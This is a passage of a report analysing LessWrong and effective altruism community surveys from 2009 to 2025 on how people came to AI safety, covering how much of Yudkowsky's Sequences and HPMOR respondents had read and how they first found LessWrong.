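# How people came to AI safety and what they had read: the evidence from community surveys, 2009 to 2025

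## Which surveys exist, and what did each one ask?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. In its early years the field had almost no presence in universities, and many of the people who joined it came from a few online communities. Since 2009, volunteers, charities and one large funder have surveyed people in and around these communities about how they arrived, what they had read and what had influenced their choices. These surveys provide most of the existing figures on how people came to the field.

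### The essays, the forum and the movement

The story usually starts with Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky became its main writers in November 2006. Over the next three years Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays, most of them for that blog, on probability, self-deception, the philosophy of science and the nature of minds. According to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, he then seeded that new site with these posts and arranged them into "sequences", collections on one theme to be read in order. Readers came to call all the essays the Sequences. The essays were published as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015.

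The new site was LessWrong, a community blog and forum that opened in early 2009 and that any reader could join. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction, and the other leading contributor, Scott Alexander, left to write the blog Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). By 2015 LessWrong was far less active. A full-time team relaunched it in late 2017, and it recovered. The site that people joined in 2020 was therefore rather different from the one that people joined in 2010.

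Yudkowsky's fiction had its own large audience. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a serial novel in which a scientifically trained Harry investigates magic by experiment. It ran online from February 2010 to March 2015 and led many readers to LessWrong. This report counts it separately from the Sequences because a person can read the novel without reading any of the essays.

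Essays on clear thinking led people to worry about AI partly because the worry came first. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the founding of Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to July 2000, six years before the blog. The Institute is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and it published the 2015 book. The essays taught readers to follow an argument to an odd conclusion, and several of them argued for one such conclusion, that a machine can be very intelligent without caring about anything humans care about. In November and December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated on the blog whether an AI might improve itself so fast that it would leave everyone else behind. The link to AI was not always visible, though. Rice's list of episodes still to be written up includes a ban on discussing the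 Institute and "friendly AI" in LessWrong's first days.

In a comment on Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* (2011), one reader reported some statistical support for the link. The reader combined three measures of attachment to LessWrong (how much of the Sequences people had read, their time in the community and the points they had earned for their posts) and compared the result with other answers from 822 respondents. Those with stronger ties named unfriendly AI as the most likely global catastrophe more often. This result fits equally well whether the Sequences persuaded people or people who already feared AI read more of them.

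Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money or careers. It took shape around 2011, and its early members gave mostly to global health charities. Reducing the risk of human extinction became a second large cause. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit from the same movement named for the number of hours in a typical working life, gives career advice. It has long urged suitable people to work on risks from AI, so someone who has never heard of LessWrong might enter the field through it.

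### First contact, reading and influence

Surveys have asked three kinds of question about how people came to AI safety, and it is easy to quote an answer to one as if it answered another.

A first-contact question is about where respondents first heard of a community or an idea. A reading question is about how much of a named text they have read. An influence question is about what mattered most to their involvement or career.

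Ana is an invented survey respondent. At seventeen she reads HPMOR and follows a link to LessWrong, where she reads about a quarter of the Sequences before losing interest. At university a friend brings her to an effective altruism group. Two years later an 80,000 Hours article convinces her to drop her plans to work in finance. She then takes AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course on AI alignment with weekly discussion groups, and finds a job in the field.

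Ana's entry point depends on the survey question. She first came across LessWrong through a fan fiction and effective altruism through a friend. On a reading question, her answer would be recorded as "about 25% of the Sequences", which might support a claim that the essays brought her in or a claim that they failed to hold her interest. On an influence question, she would probably name 80,000 Hours, or perhaps the course. All of these answers are true, so a writer could cite Ana as evidence that the essays, the fan fiction, personal contact, career advice or courses had built the field.

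Reading questions also don't record when people read something. Suppose Ben takes the course first, gets a job, and then reads all of the Sequences because his colleagues keep mentioning them. He ticks "all or nearly all", as would someone whom the essays drew into AI safety in 2008. A high reading figure therefore shows that the essays were widely read among respondents, but not that respondents read them before getting involved in AI safety.

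The LessWrong surveys asked how people first found the site. The published answers for 2022, 2023 and 2024 include HPMOR, a link from Alexander's blog, a link from another blog, a friend, a search engine and having been there since the Overcoming Bias days. They have no separate line for the Sequences, a book or a course. Someone who found one of Yudkowsky's essays through a search engine and stayed for ten years would most naturally tick "search engine". In 2024 one respondent named an e-book of the Sequences in the space meant for a referring website. The 2011 results do have a line for a class in school, which one person out of 1,090 chose.

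### Readers, altruists and entrants

Who answered each survey matters as much as the questions. LessWrong readers, effective altruists, and people who have begun working on AI safety, studying for it or looking for a job in it ("entrants" from here on) are three different populations. They overlap, but we can't infer entrants' habits directly from a survey of LessWrong readers.

Many LessWrong readers barely take part in the site, let alone in AI research. Alexander's *2012 Survey Results* (2012) list 407 lurkers, about a third of respondents, who had no account on the site. In 2011 only 43 of the 1,090 respondents gave AI as their field, and that includes AI work unrelated to safety. By 2022 the share had risen to 18% of those who answered, or 32 people. Of the LessWrong surveys, the 2024 one came closest to identifying entrants, because it asked respondents whether they considered themselves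 members of the AI alignment community. Of the 260 who answered, 62 said yes, 75 said "sorta" and 123 said no. Even those 62 may not all be entrants, since a person can feel part of a community without working in its field. Splitting them by year of arrival also leaves only a handful for each year.

Surveys of effective altruists have a similar limit. They include people who give a tenth of their income to malaria charities but never became involved in AI safety, so their answers can't show how people enter the field.

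Only a few surveys reach the entrants directly. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, ran invitation-only surveys in 2020 and 2023 of people it had funded or hoped to draw into work on catastrophic risks, of which AI was the largest. The organisers of AI safety courses have surveyed their participants. Nearly all of these participants are entrants, but the surveys miss entrants who never found a course. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and the broader effective altruism community separately, which makes it possible to tell the two groups apart. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reports a total of about 375 people across both surveys.

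### The surveys themselves

The LessWrong census is the longest series. Alexander began it in 2009, and successive volunteers have continued it, several under pseudonyms. Its home page, *The LessWrong Community Census*, gives its main purpose as providing data for readers to learn from and argue over, followed by learning about the site's users and then curiosity. It does not list finding out how people enter AI safety as a purpose. The names in the table come from LessWrong's *Surveys* index, and most of the counts come from the running tally in *2022 Survey Results* (2023) by Screwtape, the volunteer who has run the census since then.

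| Census | Who ran it | Respondents | Questions that bear on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Scott Alexander | 166 | Reading (of Overcoming Bias) |
| 2011 | Scott Alexander | 1,090 | First contact, reading |
| 2012 | Scott Alexander | 1,195 | First contact, reading |
| 2013 | Scott Alexander | 1,636 | First contact, reading |
| 2014 | Scott Alexander | 1,503 | First contact, reading |
| 2016 | Elo and namespace | 3,083 | Use of LessWrong, blogs and other media |
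| 2017 | namespace | about 300 | No results on LessWrong's index |
| 2020 | B Jacobs | 61 | Demographics |
| 2022 | Screwtape | 186 | First contact, reading |
| 2023 | Screwtape | 558 | First contact, reading |
| 2024 | Screwtape | 279 | First contact, reading |

A survey's year label doesn't always match the year it was run or its results were published. Screwtape opened the "2022" census at the end of January 2023, and Alexander published the results for 2013 and 2014 the following January in each case. The number of respondents peaked in 2016, even though the site itself was close to its lowest point. That year's organisers addressed the LessWrong "diaspora", meaning readers who had moved on to other blogs and forums, so the 3,083 respondents are not the same sort of sample as the 1,503 in 2014.

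Almost no information is available from the 2017 census. One forum user, who tallied the turnout of every census up to then in *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*, was still hoping for a write-up and said that 300 responses were better than none. With only 61 answers in 2020, the series effectively has a gap between 2016 and 2022. The gap is unfortunate because AI safety grew from a small specialism into a recognisable profession in those years.

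Screwtape's *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) was open until at least 7 January 2026. Screwtape promised an analysis later that month, but LessWrong's index has no results from it. The earlier *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025) describes the draft as a copy of the 2024 questions with some changes. Screwtape dropped the questions on language models and was inclined to cut most of those on politics and IQ. The planned cuts did not include the questions on first contact and reading, so the 2025 data can probably extend the series once they are released.

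The wording of the reading question has changed since 2009. That year, Alexander left a blank space for people to say how much of Overcoming Bias they had read, including Hanson's posts as well as Yudkowsky's. Some people answered in words, such as "most of it", so Alexander converted these to numbers, counting "most" as 75% and "a bit" as 25%. *Survey Results* (2009) describes this as unscientific. By 2011 the question had a scale and covered only the Sequences. The scale ran from never having looked at them, through a quick glance and then steps of a quarter, to almost all. Surveys from 2022 onwards add an answer for people who had never heard of the Sequences and another for those who had read only "the highlights", a short selection. The top of the scale has stayed nearly the same since 2011, so comparisons over time are safest there.

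The second long series is the EA Survey. According to the EA Forum, Rethink Charity ran the first one in 2014, and the research group Rethink Priorities now runs it annually, though the most recent rounds were in 2020, 2022 and 2024. The 2024 round had roughly 40% fewer respondents than the 2022 round. The survey has included both first-contact and influence questions, but about effective altruism as a whole, not AI safety. It is not fully independent of the LessWrong census, because posts on LessWrong invited readers to take the EA Survey in 2014, 2015, 2018, 2019 and 2020, so some people will have filled in both.

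### The claim to be tested

People in these communities often say that the Sequences were once the usual way into AI safety. In their account, a bright young programmer found the essays, read them for months, and then wanted to work on the problem. They say later arrivals heard about the essays from older colleagues but skipped them, and instead read a book such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) or signed up for a structured course.

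This can be right only if most early entrants read the essays before they entered, and a smaller share of later entrants did. Books and courses must also have gained over the same period and among the same kind of people, because a rise among effective altruists cannot explain a fall among LessWrong readers. Books are also hard to separate from the essays. The Sequences have themselves been a book since 2015, and Bostrom was listed as a contributor on one of the earliest versions of Overcoming Bias, the blog where the Sequences began.

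The essays' share of newcomers could also fall without anything replacing them. Suppose 50 people a year entered the field in its early days, 40 of them through the essays, and 500 a year enter now, 60 of them through the essays. The essays' share would have fallen from 80% to 12%, but the number of people they bring in would have risen by half. In that case, books and courses would have brought in people the essays were never going to reach, rather than displacing the essays. Most of these surveys report only percentages, which aren't enough to distinguish this case from one in which readers abandoned the essays for something else.

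## How many early LessWrong readers had read the rationality essays?

The surveys of people entering AI safety all date from 2020 or later. For the earlier years, when the essays were supposedly the usual way into the field, the closest evidence comes from the five LessWrong censuses that Scott Alexander ran between 2009 and 2014. From 2011 on, roughly a quarter of respondents said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, the site's several hundred founding essays, and a little over half said they had read at least half. About three in ten said they had read less than a quarter of them or none at all.

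### How much people had read

The 2009 answers are the hardest to use. Alexander converted people's descriptions of their reading into percentages, and on average they had read about half of Overcoming Bias, with slightly more of Yudkowsky's posts than of Hanson's. *Survey Results* gives only this average, which would be the same if all 166 people had read half the blog or if 83 had read all of it and 83 none. Respondents had been around for 13.6 months on average, so many had arrived while Yudkowsky was still writing. For them, reading the essays meant keeping up with a blog, which is a much smaller commitment than working through an archive.

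From 2011 respondents chose from a scale, and in 2012 Alexander added an answer for people who hadn't known that the Sequences existed.

| How much of the Sequences | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never knew they existed | – | 99 (8.4%) | 119 (7.3%) | 106 (7.1%) |
| Never looked at them | 89 (8.2%) | 23 (1.9%) | 48 (2.9%) | 42 (2.8%) |
| A quick glance (2011), or less than a quarter | 234 (21.5%) | 227 (19.2%) | 330 (20.2%) | 270 (18.0%) |
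| About a quarter | 170 (15.6%) | 145 (12.3%) | 200 (12.2%) | 181 (12.0%) |
| About half | 169 (15.5%) | 164 (13.9%) | 271 (16.6%) | 209 (13.9%) |
| About three quarters | 167 (15.3%) | 203 (17.2%) | 225 (13.8%) | 242 (16.1%) |
| All or nearly all | 253 (23.2%) | 306 (25.9%) | 419 (25.6%) | 427 (28.4%) |
| No answer | 8 (0.7%) | 16 (1.4%) | 24 (1.5%) | 26 (1.7%) |
| **Half or more** | **589 (54.0%)** | **673 (56.9%)** | **915 (55.9%)** | **878 (58.4%)** |
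| Total | 1,090 | 1,183 | 1,636 | 1,503 |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts because a few of the published ones are wrong. *2011 Survey Results*, for example, lists the 234 people who had taken a quick glance at the essays as 32.5% of the sample, but they were 21.5%. The published 2012 figure for people who had read nearly everything is one percentage point too low. The 2012 counts add up to 1,183, although 1,195 people took part. The 330 people in the less-than-a-quarter row for 2013 are the total minus the other answers. This number is probably right, because the group's share is close to its share in 2012 and 2014.

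If we count a quick glance, or anything under a quarter, as a tenth of the essays and "nearly all" as the whole, respondents who answered had read an average of 49% in 2011 and 53% in 2014, similar to Alexander's rough figure for 2009. But few individuals were close to this average. In each of the four years, the two largest groups were people who had read nearly everything and people who had read only a little. Someone who got past the first few essays seems to have had a decent chance of finishing them.

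The share of respondents who had read nearly all the essays rose from 23.2% in 2011 to 28.4% in 2014. That is a bigger change than chance would usually produce between two random samples of this size, but these samples weren't random, and many people answered in more than one year. In 2012, 38.7% of respondents had taken an earlier census. By 2014, according to Alexander's *2014 Survey Results* (2015), 50.4% had (757 of 1,503). People who stay on a site for years have more time to finish its archive. If 35% of repeat respondents and 19% of first-timers had read nearly all the essays in both 2012 and 2014, the overall share would still have risen from about 25% to 27%, with no change in how much newcomers had read.

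So the rise isn't good evidence that newcomers had become keener on the essays. There's no sign of a fall either, so if books or courses did replace the essays among LessWrong readers, it happened after these censuses. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, too late to have had much effect on the figures.

### What brought them to the site

Alexander published no figures on how respondents to his 2009 census first found the community. LessWrong was only a few months old at the time, but respondents had been in the community for 13.6 months on average, so most must have come from Overcoming Bias. The later censuses give more detail.

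| How respondents found LessWrong | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There since the Overcoming Bias days | 302 (27.7%) | 265 (22.4%) | 285 (17.4%) | 210 (14.0%) |
| HPMOR | 196 (18.0%) | 262 (22.1%) | 400 (24.4%) | 385 (25.6%) |
| A link, mostly from other blogs | 259 (23.8%) | 23.5% | 373 (22.8%) | 464 (30.9%) |
| A friend | 121 (11.1%) | 147 (12.4%) | 241 (14.7%) | 199 (13.2%) |
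| A search engine | 96 (8.8%) | – | 148 (9.0%) | 114 (7.6%) |
| A school class or course | 1 (0.1%) | – | 1 (0.1%) | – |

A dash means the published results have no figure. The jump in links in 2014 may be partly due to wording, since the published label was "a link" that year but a link on another blog in earlier years.

The first row is the closest thing to a count of people who came because of the essays. These respondents were already reading the blog where Yudkowsky was publishing them, although some may have come for Hanson. They made up more than a quarter of the sample in 2011, and by 2014 their share had halved. If they were the only ones who had read the essays thoroughly, the share of respondents who had read nearly all of the essays should have fallen too.

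In 2014, 427 people had read nearly all of the Sequences, but only 210 had been around since Overcoming Bias. Even if all 210 had read nearly everything, the other 217 readers must have arrived later, so at least half of those who had read nearly everything had gone back and read the archive. If everyone outside the Overcoming Bias group counts as a later arrival, between 17% and 33% of later arrivals had read nearly all of the Sequences. In the 2011 data, Alexander noticed that fewer people had read nearly everything (253) than had been there since the blog (302), which means that at least 49 of the people from the blog had not.

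HPMOR was the largest single source of new readers. Less than two years after its first chapter, it had brought in 196 respondents, compared with 259 for all other blogs and websites together. Of those 259, 134 named the site they came from, and only 18 of them named the most common one, the blog Common Sense Atheism. No individual site came close to HPMOR in later years either. In 2014, HPMOR had brought in 385 respondents, and the top site, Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, had brought in 40.

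HPMOR's share grew partly because of a decline in the Overcoming Bias group, who by definition couldn't have come through the novel. Without that group, HPMOR's share rose from 25% in 2011 to about 30% in 2013 and 2014, a smaller increase than the table suggests. The share had levelled off before the novel ended in March 2015. Alexander had the impression that the novel was bringing in more women. In 2012, about 14% of the people who came through it were women, compared with about 10% of all respondents, a difference Alexander considered minor.

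Only one respondent in 2011 and one in 2013 had found LessWrong through a school class. AGI Safety Fundamentals and similar courses were still years away, so these figures are a baseline and don't measure how well those courses later did.

### The novel and the essays

People were much more likely to finish Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, HPMOR, than his rationality essays, the Sequences. In 2012, 659 respondents (55.7%) had read all the chapters of HPMOR published so far, while 306 had read nearly all of the Sequences. The ratio was again about two to one in 2013 (912 against 419) and in 2014 (897 against 427). Alexander seems to have assumed that readers were more likely to know the novel. In the 2012 results, he recommended the Sequences to people who had never heard of them by telling them that the author also wrote the Harry Potter story.

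Counting everyone who had read at least some of each work gives the opposite result. In 2012, 1,045 people (88.3%) had read at least a little of the Sequences, while 849 (71.8%) had started HPMOR. Some of the difference arises because more people skipped the HPMOR question, but among those who answered each question, the essays still lead by 89.5% to 79.5%. The 2014 figures show the same pattern. The Sequences are easier to sample because an essay takes a few minutes to read and other people on the site link to them constantly. Readers have to seek out a novel, but once they start, the plot keeps them reading.

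The published survey results don't break down reading of the Sequences by how people found LessWrong, so they don't show how much the people who came through the novel HPMOR went on to read. The 2014 figures do give a lower limit for how many of them had read any of the essays. That year, 148 respondents had never heard of the Sequences or never looked at them, and another 26 didn't answer. Even if all 174 were among the 385 people who came through the novel, the other 211, or 55%, had read at least some of the essays. The true figure is probably much higher, since the 174 are unlikely all to have come by the same route.

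At least 512 of the 897 people who had finished the novel HPMOR in 2014 had found LessWrong in some other way. Some probably read it because other people on the site were talking about it. As with the essays, high readership doesn't show that the novel brought people to the site.

### How many of these readers were heading for AI safety?

Few respondents worked on AI of any kind. In 2012, 39 people (3.3%) gave AI as their profession, and the number stayed between 39 and 47 in the four censuses from 2011 to 2014. Even if all 39 had read the Sequences from end to end, they would have been only about one in eight of the 306 respondents who had.

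Respondents' professions at the time of the survey are a poor guide to their later careers. In 2012, 476 respondents were students and the median age was 26. A mathematics undergraduate who had just finished the essays and went on to join a safety organisation in 2016 would appear in that census as a mathematics student. Alexander didn't follow respondents into their later careers, so we can infer little from the 39 about how many future entrants were in the sample.

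The question on catastrophes is a more direct measure of what people believed. Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Only around one person in seven chose unfriendly AI, even though LessWrong was the forum most closely associated with fear of AI. In 2012, 160 people (13.5%) chose it, behind an engineered pandemic (272) and environmental collapse (171). The share was 16.5% in 2011, 14.2% in 2013 and 16.2% in 2014, and an engineered pandemic came first in all four years.

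These totals limit how many readers the essays can have persuaded of that view. In 2012, 673 respondents had read half or more of the Sequences. Only 160 respondents named AI, so at least 513 of those readers (76%) named something else or gave no answer. They may still have been concerned about AI. Someone can think a pandemic is more likely and still consider AI the better problem to work on, for instance because fewer people are working on it or because it is more likely to kill everyone rather than 90% of people.

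Respondents in 2014 broadly sympathised with the mission of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, rating their agreement at 3.9 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. They were less sure that it was effective, at 3.2. At least three quarters of those who answered a question about donations had given nothing to MIRI or its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches workshops on reasoning. The average donation was $512 because a small number of people gave large amounts. Respondents also named their favourite posts that year. The most popular was *An Alien God*, an essay by Yudkowsky on evolution, with 11 votes. Of the ten posts listed, only *That Alien Message*, with six votes, was mainly about how a superhuman intelligence might outthink its makers.

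### Did heavier readers worry more about AI?

No published breakdown for these years shows how concern about AI varied with how much of the Sequences people had read. The closest is the 2011 commenter's analysis mentioned earlier, which linked fear of unfriendly AI to a combined measure of Sequence reading, time in the community and karma (the points users earn for their posts). The full comment, posted below *2011 Survey Results*, makes the finding somewhat stronger, because people who scored higher on this measure also gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe and expected an earlier Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses our own and transforms the world.

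Time in the community could explain these results. People who joined in 2007 found a blog whose main author was already preoccupied with AI, and they may have differed from those who came later through a Harry Potter story. The commenter checked this by removing time from the measure and using only karma and reading. The link with AI remained, as did every other result except that people with closer ties were more libertarian. This makes it less likely that the link with AI just reflects the views of people who joined early.

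But the measure still included karma, which depends partly on writing things that other users approve of. The commenter gave no effect size for the AI result and, after the overall test came out significant, judged the differences between categories by eye. The same person later commented that, in the 2011 results, people who had read a middling amount of the Sequences tended to give the highest odds for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), a pattern that didn't appear for karma or time. So reading might explain most of the AI result or hardly any of it.

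The results for cryonics are a reason not to put much weight on any one of these correlations. In 2009 people who had been around longer and read more were more likely to believe that cryonics would work. In 2011 those with closer ties were less likely to believe it, and in 2012 Alexander found no effect of time in the community. Belief in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, another favourite subject of Yudkowsky's, was correlated with closer involvement in all three years. But the analysis of the 2013 census, which used a much stricter test, found nothing of interest for time in the community, and the published results suggested that time on the site had not changed people's views. The evidence for a link between ties to LessWrong and naming AI as the main danger comes only from the 2011 survey.

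The 2014 survey offers some indirect support. Belief in many worlds, cryonics, atheism and the simulation hypothesis tended to go together with support for MIRI. The survey analysis called this the "Agrees with the Sequences" factor, and described it as weird that belief in global catastrophic risk was negatively correlated with it. The most likely explanation is that the item labelled "Global Catastrophic Risk" actually recorded the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. Its average answer was 72%, close to the 2011 average of 68% for the probability that humanity would reach 2100 *without* such a catastrophe. On that reading, the item's correlation of −0.17 with agreement with MIRI's mission would mean that people who shared the institute's concerns thought a catastrophe more likely, as in 2011.

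That finding is about agreement, not reading. A person could hold all of these beliefs without reading any of the essays, and the published correlations for 2014 don't include the reading question. In the 2009 survey, 85 of the 114 people with an opinion on the Singularity preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 preferred Hanson's, but nobody reported whether Yudkowsky's supporters had read more of his posts.

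All of these comparisons also leave out people who had left LessWrong. In 2011 another commenter suggested that Alexander ask which beliefs the Sequences had changed, but later conceded that a LessWrong survey couldn't measure how persuasive the Sequences were, because that would also require answers from people who had read them and left. Some of the missing people will have read a few essays, found them unconvincing and never come back. Others may have been convinced, started doing research on AI safety and stopped reading the forum. The censuses don't show which group was larger.

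## Did later LessWrong readers read less of the essays?

Respondents to the most recent LessWrong censuses had read more of the Sequences than earlier respondents. The share who had read all or nearly all of them fell from 29% in 2014 to 23% in 2016, but was around 40% in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The recent samples contain more long-standing members and fewer casual visitors, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that newcomers were reading more.

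| Census | Answers | All or nearly all | Half or more | None | No LessWrong account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,082 | 23.4% | 54.4% | 8.2% | – |
| 2012 | 1,167 | 26.2% | 57.7% | 10.5% | 34% |
| 2013 | 1,612 | 26.0% | 56.8% | 10.4% | – |
| 2014 | 1,477 | 28.9% | 59.4% | 10.0% | 35% |
| 2016 | 2,086 | 23.3% | 51.2% | 15.1% | 54% |
| 2022 | 184 | 39.7% | 69.0% | 10.3% | 13% |
| 2023 | 552 | 38.2% | 59.4% | 9.2% | 23% |
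| 2024 | 270 | 41.1% | 64.4% | 9.6% | 16% |

The reading columns include only people who answered that question, so the figures for 2011 to 2014 are slightly higher than the shares of all respondents given earlier. "None" covers people who had never heard of the Sequences and people who knew of them but had never looked at them. Even with random samples, chance could move the 2022 and 2024 figures for "all or nearly all" by six or seven points either way, so the differences between the last three censuses mean little.

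Four censuses are missing from the table. In 2009 Alexander asked about the whole of Overcoming Bias, and LessWrong's index has no results for 2017 or 2025. The 2020 survey was a short demographic one. The moderators kept it off the front page, and one person who read the site almost daily never saw it. LessWrong's own team had planned a fuller survey for around April 2020, but the pandemic changed its priorities.

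The wording of the top answer has barely changed, from "almost all" in 2011 to "all or almost all" in 2016 and "all or nearly all" since 2022. The question doesn't mention the 2015 book, so people who read the essays there had to decide how much of the Sequences they had covered.

The "highlights" answer added in 2022 matters more. LessWrong points newcomers to this short selection, for example in *Open Thread Fall 2024* (2024), a page for general discussion and introductions. Only 6 respondents in 2022, 27 in 2023 and 13 in 2024 said they had read just the highlights, between 3% and 5% each year. In earlier years these people would probably have ticked "less than 25%", so the new answer shouldn't affect the columns for half or more.

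### The scattered readers of 2016

Only the 2016 census seems to show a decline, and it also had the most unusual sample. This "diaspora" survey ran from 24 March to 1 May, according to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016). One of its organisers, namespace, had started it as market research for a planned website with a similar audience, which is why so many of its questions were about other blogs and what people wanted from a successor to LessWrong.

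The answers suggest that most of the community had moved elsewhere. Of those who answered a question about blogs, 64% regularly read Alexander's Slate Star Codex and 13% regularly read LessWrong. When asked which communities they were active in, 832 people chose Slate Star Codex and 353 chose LessWrong. About 85% hadn't commented on LessWrong in the past year.

HPMOR had kept more of its readership than the essays had. Of the 1,781 people who answered a question about the novel, 1,103 (62%) had read all of it, while 487 respondents had read nearly all of the Sequences. In 2014, about 60% of all respondents had read every HPMOR chapter published so far. The most widely read story on the 2016 list was Orson Scott Card's science fiction novel *Ender's Game*, at 67%.

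The 2016 survey also included a fake blog and a fake story to catch people who claimed to have read everything. Only 12 of 1,705 people said they read the blog regularly or sometimes, and 6 of 1,702 said they had finished the story. So people ticking boxes carelessly can't explain much of the reading figures, although this check wouldn't catch someone who had read 60% of the Sequences and rounded up to "all".

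Much of the apparent fall in reading may come from the growing share of lurkers, who made up 35% of respondents in 2014 and 54% in 2016. Over the same period, the share of respondents who had read nearly all the Sequences fell from 29% to 23%. The growth in lurkers would explain that whole fall if 10% of lurkers and 39% of account holders had read nearly all the Sequences in both years. Nobody published the real rates for the two groups. A gap that wide is possible, since people who care enough to open an account probably read more, but a smaller gap would leave part of the decline unexplained.

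The 2016 figure also leaves out 997 people, almost a third of the sample, who didn't answer the reading question. If none of them had read nearly all the essays, the share would be 16% instead of 23%. The true figure is probably between the two, since people with little interest in LessWrong had less reason to answer a page of questions about it.

Applying the same made-up rates to the recent censuses, in which far fewer respondents were lurkers, gives 32% to 35% who would have read nearly everything. The actual figures were 38% to 41%. So even if the number of lurkers explained the whole fall in 2016, it would explain only about two-thirds of the rise since then.

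### Newcomers and long-standing members

Long-standing members could account for the rest. Overcoming Bias was five years old when Alexander ran the 2011 census, so almost nobody could have been in the community longer than that. In each year from 2022 to 2024, 43% to 45% of those who gave a figure had been in it for more than five years.

The answers to the reading question fit this explanation. In both 2014 and 2023, 59.4% of respondents had read at least half the essays, but the share of those readers who had read nearly all of them rose from 49% to 64%. If the essays had become more popular with newcomers, we would expect more people to have got halfway. A rise in finishing alone looks more like the result of readers having had extra years to finish, or of less committed readers having left.

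No published table splits reading by time in the community, but the totals limit what could have happened. In 2024, 142 respondents had been in the community for five years or less and 115 for longer, and 41% overall had read nearly all the essays. If the share among the newcomers was 23%, the same as in the 2011 sample, it must have been 63% among the long-standing members, which is high but believable for people who have stayed so long. If the newcomers' share had halved to 12%, the long-standing members' share would have to be 77%, which is much harder to believe. A collapse in reading among the newcomers who take the census therefore looks unlikely, but a modest fall or a rise could easily fit these totals.

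First-time respondents provide a second check. According to *2022 Survey Results*, 131 people (72%) had never taken an earlier census. That year 127 people had read at least half the Sequences. At least 72 of the first-timers (55%) must have been among them, even if the 127 also included everyone who had taken a census before or didn't say. That minimum is not far below the 59% for the whole 2014 sample. In 2023, when 64.6% were first-timers, the same calculation gives a minimum of 34%. By 2024 the share of first-timers had fallen to 43.9%, and the minimum is too low to be useful.

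But many of the first-timers in 2022 weren't new to LessWrong. The previous census with a large turnout was in 2016, so someone who joined in 2017 and read the site every day for five years could have been taking the census for the first time. The 55% figure is good evidence that people who arrived after the early years, or who had ignored the early censuses, still read the essays, but it is much weaker evidence about people who had arrived in the past year.

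Alexander's essays don't seem to have replaced Yudkowsky's either. In 2022 and 2023, Screwtape asked how much people had read of the Codex, a collection of Alexander's posts. In 2023, 25% of respondents had read all or nearly all of it, compared with 38% for the Sequences, and the gap was about the same in 2022. Slate Star Codex did overtake LessWrong as a blog to follow, as the 2016 figures show, but its followers could still read the Sequences.

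These surveys show little sign of a rival book. When Screwtape asked for favourite books in 2022, 15 of the 113 people who answered named HPMOR. Two named *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, and no more than one named Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The question covered books of any kind, including novels, so the answers are weak evidence about what brought people to AI safety.

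### How recent readers found the site

HPMOR was still the most common way of finding LessWrong in each of these censuses.

| How respondents found LessWrong | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPMOR | 542 (26.4%) | 51 (28.8%) | 149 (28.5%) | 57 (21.9%) |
| Slate Star Codex or Astral Codex Ten | 241 (11.7%) | 16 (9.0%) | 85 (16.3%) | 45 (17.3%) |
| A friend | 265 (12.9%) | 24 (13.6%) | 58 (11.1%) | 33 (12.7%) |
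| A search engine | 131 (6.4%) | 29 (16.4%) | 39 (7.5%) | 22 (8.5%) |
| There since the Overcoming Bias days | 171 (8.3%) | 18 (10.2%) | 41 (7.8%) | 20 (7.7%) |
| An effective altruism site | – | – | 21 (4.0%) | 13 (5.0%) |

These totals combine people who arrived in 2008 with people who arrived a month before the survey. For 2023, there are separate figures for respondents who had been in the community for five years or less, and subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for everyone else.

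| Route, 2023 census | Five years or less | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| HPMOR | 65 (21.5%) | 84 (38.0%) |
| Slate Star Codex or Astral Codex Ten | 56 (18.5%) | 29 (13.1%) |
| A friend | 39 (12.9%) | 19 (8.6%) |
| Another blog | 33 (10.9%) | 17 (7.7%) |
| A search engine | 25 (8.3%) | 14 (6.3%) |
| An effective altruism site | 20 (6.6%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| There since the Overcoming Bias days | 4 (1.3%) | 37 (16.7%) |
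| All who answered | 302 | 221 |

In 2023, HPMOR had brought in 22% of recent arrivals, compared with 46% of longer-standing members outside the Overcoming Bias group. That gap probably exaggerates how much the novel's pull had weakened. The equivalent of the 46% figure was only about 30% in 2014 and 2016, so people who came through the novel seem to have been more likely to stay, or at least to keep filling in surveys. It is fairer to compare the 22% with that earlier 30%, which shows a moderate decline.

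Effective altruism sites are the clearest new route, since 20 of the 21 people who came that way were in the recent group. But the numbers are small, and most recent arrivals still came through Yudkowsky's fiction, a blog, a friend or a search engine.

In the 2024 breakdown of people who had been in the community for a year or less, nine came through Alexander's blog, eight through HPMOR, seven through another blog and three through an effective altruism site. The breakdown covers 42 people, but only 26 respondents said they had been in the community for a year or less. The other 16 or so had probably left the question about time blank. The numbers are too small to rank the top three routes, but people were still finding the site through HPMOR, a fan fiction that had ended almost ten years earlier.

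### AI work and AI courses

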